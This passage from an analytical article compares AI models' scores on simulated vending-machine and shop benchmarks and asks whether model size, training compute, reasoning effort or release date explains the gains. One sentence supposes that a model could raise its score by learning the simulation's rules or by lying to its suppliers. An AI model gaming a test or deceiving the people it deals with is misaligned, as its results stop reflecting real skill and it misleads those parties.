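| Tripling every year from November 2026 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |

The balance tripled over the past year, so the last row and a straight line fit the start and end of that year equally well, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

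There is reason to expect profits to grow faster than a straight line for a while, because profit is roughly the number of items sold times the profit on each. An agent that sells 30% more items and makes 30% more on each earns 69% more. Better bargaining therefore adds more profit when the agent also keeps its machine full.

But growth has to slow at some point, because one machine can sell only so much and suppliers will lower their prices only so far. Gemini 4 Carbon made about $44 a day, so at that rate an agent that started a month sooner would earn only about $1,300 more.

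Different problems have also limited the scores at different times. In early 2025, a model could gain a lot by not collapsing, while the leading models now have to earn more through better bargaining, stocking and pricing. There is no reason to expect each kind of improvement to raise scores by the same amount per month.

A model could also reach $63,000 without becoming a better shopkeeper, by learning the simulation's rules or by lying more successfully to its suppliers.

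### Anthropic's models since April

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by only $245. Of the six later Claude models in the table, only Opus 5 earned more than Opus 4.7, and that difference is well within the margin of error.

Two of the low scores came one after the other, first from Opus 4.8, which lacked the earlier business training, and then from Fable 5. A trend line through the record scores skips both models, so it hides that anyone buying the newest model in May or June would have got one that was worse at running a shop than an earlier model.

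Anthropic's models kept improving at coding over the same months. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 5 failed 42% fewer tasks than Opus 4.7, but it earned only 2% more money with the vending machine. Petersson said Vending-Bench has lately tested whether heavy training on long coding tasks carries over to other work, such as running a business. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, it doesn't seem to have carried over much.

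The results in mathematics are similar. Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it earned 44% less than Sol in the vending machine test.

General test scores don't predict the order either. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis combines several tests in its Intelligence Index, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57 (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Despite these similar scores, Opus 5.5 finished its simulated year with a little over half as much money as either of the others. Fable 5.2 later took first place on the index with 65 (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*), but it came twelfth at running a vending machine.

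However, the stagnation may be specific to this simulation, since Fable 5 did far better than Opus 4.7 on CEO-Bench and led the football benchmark.

### Four things people call scale

People often attribute better scores to the increasing "scale" of models, which can mean at least four things that don't necessarily increase together.

Release date is the easiest variable to measure, but it isn't really a cause of higher scores. A model released in September may differ from one released in April in size, data, training methods and the tasks it practised. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits work on pre-training (initial training on huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning and alignment together, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them made the model better at selling drinks.

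*Model size* is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The companies behind the leading models generally don't publish it, but most sell larger and smaller models of the same generation, and several benchmarks have tested both. The table below assumes that the model a company presents as more powerful is larger. The assumption is least certain for the two GPT-5.6 models.

| Benchmark | Larger model | Smaller model |
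|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: $2,218 | Claude 3.5 Haiku: $373 |
| Vending-Bench | Gemini 1.5 Pro: $594 | Gemini 1.5 Flash: $572 |
| Vending-Bench | GPT-4o: $335 | GPT-4o mini: $582 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6: $8,018 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: $7,204 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-5.6 Terra: $7,343 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
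| YC-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6: $1.27 million | Claude Sonnet 4.6: $104,000 |
| CoffeeBench | Claude Opus 5.5: $5,577 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: $15,925 |
| CoffeeBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5: $15,925 | Claude Haiku 5.5: $5,040 |

The larger model won seven of the nine comparisons. If size made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in eleven, and several of the wins are too small to be strong evidence. So larger models probably have some advantage, but it isn't large or reliable.

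CoffeeBench is the clearest exception, with Sonnet 5.5 making nearly three times as much as Opus 5.5. However, Opus's profit was much higher in a different harness, which suggests that much of the difference came from how Opus worked with its tools. Sonnet 5.5 also finished slightly more tasks than Opus 5.5 on Android Bench 2.0.

Among OpenAI's models, the change of generation raised the final balance more than the step up to the larger, most expensive model. GPT-6 Sol finished with $4,809 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra finished with $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol, a difference about as large as Astra's margin of error. Running Astra for a simulated year also costs $706 more in fees than running GPT-6 Sol.

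*Training computation* is the amount of arithmetic a developer spends on training a model. For pre-training, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

Training a smaller model can therefore take more computation than training a larger one if the smaller model trains on enough extra text. Reinforcement learning adds more computation. GPT-6 Sol could be no larger than GPT-5.6 Sol and still have had much more training, or it could have had better training with the same amount of computation. Without published figures for either model, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from additional computation.

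A developer could measure how scores change with computation by training several models on the same data with different amounts of computation and running each through the simulation. Researchers often plot such curves for simpler measures, such as how well a model predicts text, but none seems to exist for business simulations.

*Reasoning at the time of use* is easier to study, because anyone with access to a model can change its effort setting. In Vending-Bench 2, more effort helped Opus 4.7, hurt Opus 4.8 and made little difference to Fable 5. Fable 5.2's results also suggest that the benefits of more reasoning are limited. Extensive reasoning took it to the top of the Intelligence Index but evidently didn't make it strong at running a shop. According to O'Shei, it took an average of 45 minutes per task on the index and generated 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing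 systems.

Record scores have risen with later releases, while larger models and extra reasoning have only sometimes helped. Judging by Opus 4.8, what a developer includes in training can matter as much as release date, size or reasoning.

### Higher scores and a smaller gap

Whether the gap is closing depends on what we measure it against. It is closing relative to the $63,000 estimate, of which the best model had 9% in November 2025 and 26% a year later. Against the lower figure of $31,600, the share rose from 17% to 52%. Because the estimate is fixed, any new record narrows this gap.

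From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems that the model got wrong fell from 17.0% to 2.4%, a drop of 86%. In the vending-machine test, its shortfall from the $63,000 target fell by 11%, or by 27% if $31,600 is the better target. By this measure, OpenAI's models improved at running a vending machine, but much more at mathematics.

This comparison will soon stop working because the mathematics benchmark has run out of hard questions. A model that scores 97.6% can gain at most 2.4 more points, so almost any rise in the vending balance will look like catching up, even though models are still getting better at mathematics.

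AI models also show some signs of progress in running real businesses. Petersson said that Andon Labs' real vending machines did poorly at first, became workable about six months later and eventually seemed too easy a test, so the company moved on to a café. The improvement probably came from better tools and experience with the first machines as well as from better models.

Nobody has tracked the most important comparison, the one with people, over time. The three beginners in MerchantBench provide a fixed baseline of RMB 217,610, but the published results stop at models from the summer of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol made about RMB 53,000 on that benchmark in its better harness. GPT-6 Astra's balance in Vending-Bench 2 is 61% higher than Sol's. If Astra beat Sol by the same proportion in MerchantBench, it would finish with about RMB 85,000, or 39% of what the beginners made.

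That is only a guess, since getting better at negotiating the price of cola might help little in a store where choosing the right products matters most. The researchers could test it by running GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon through MerchantBench, without recruiting any more people.
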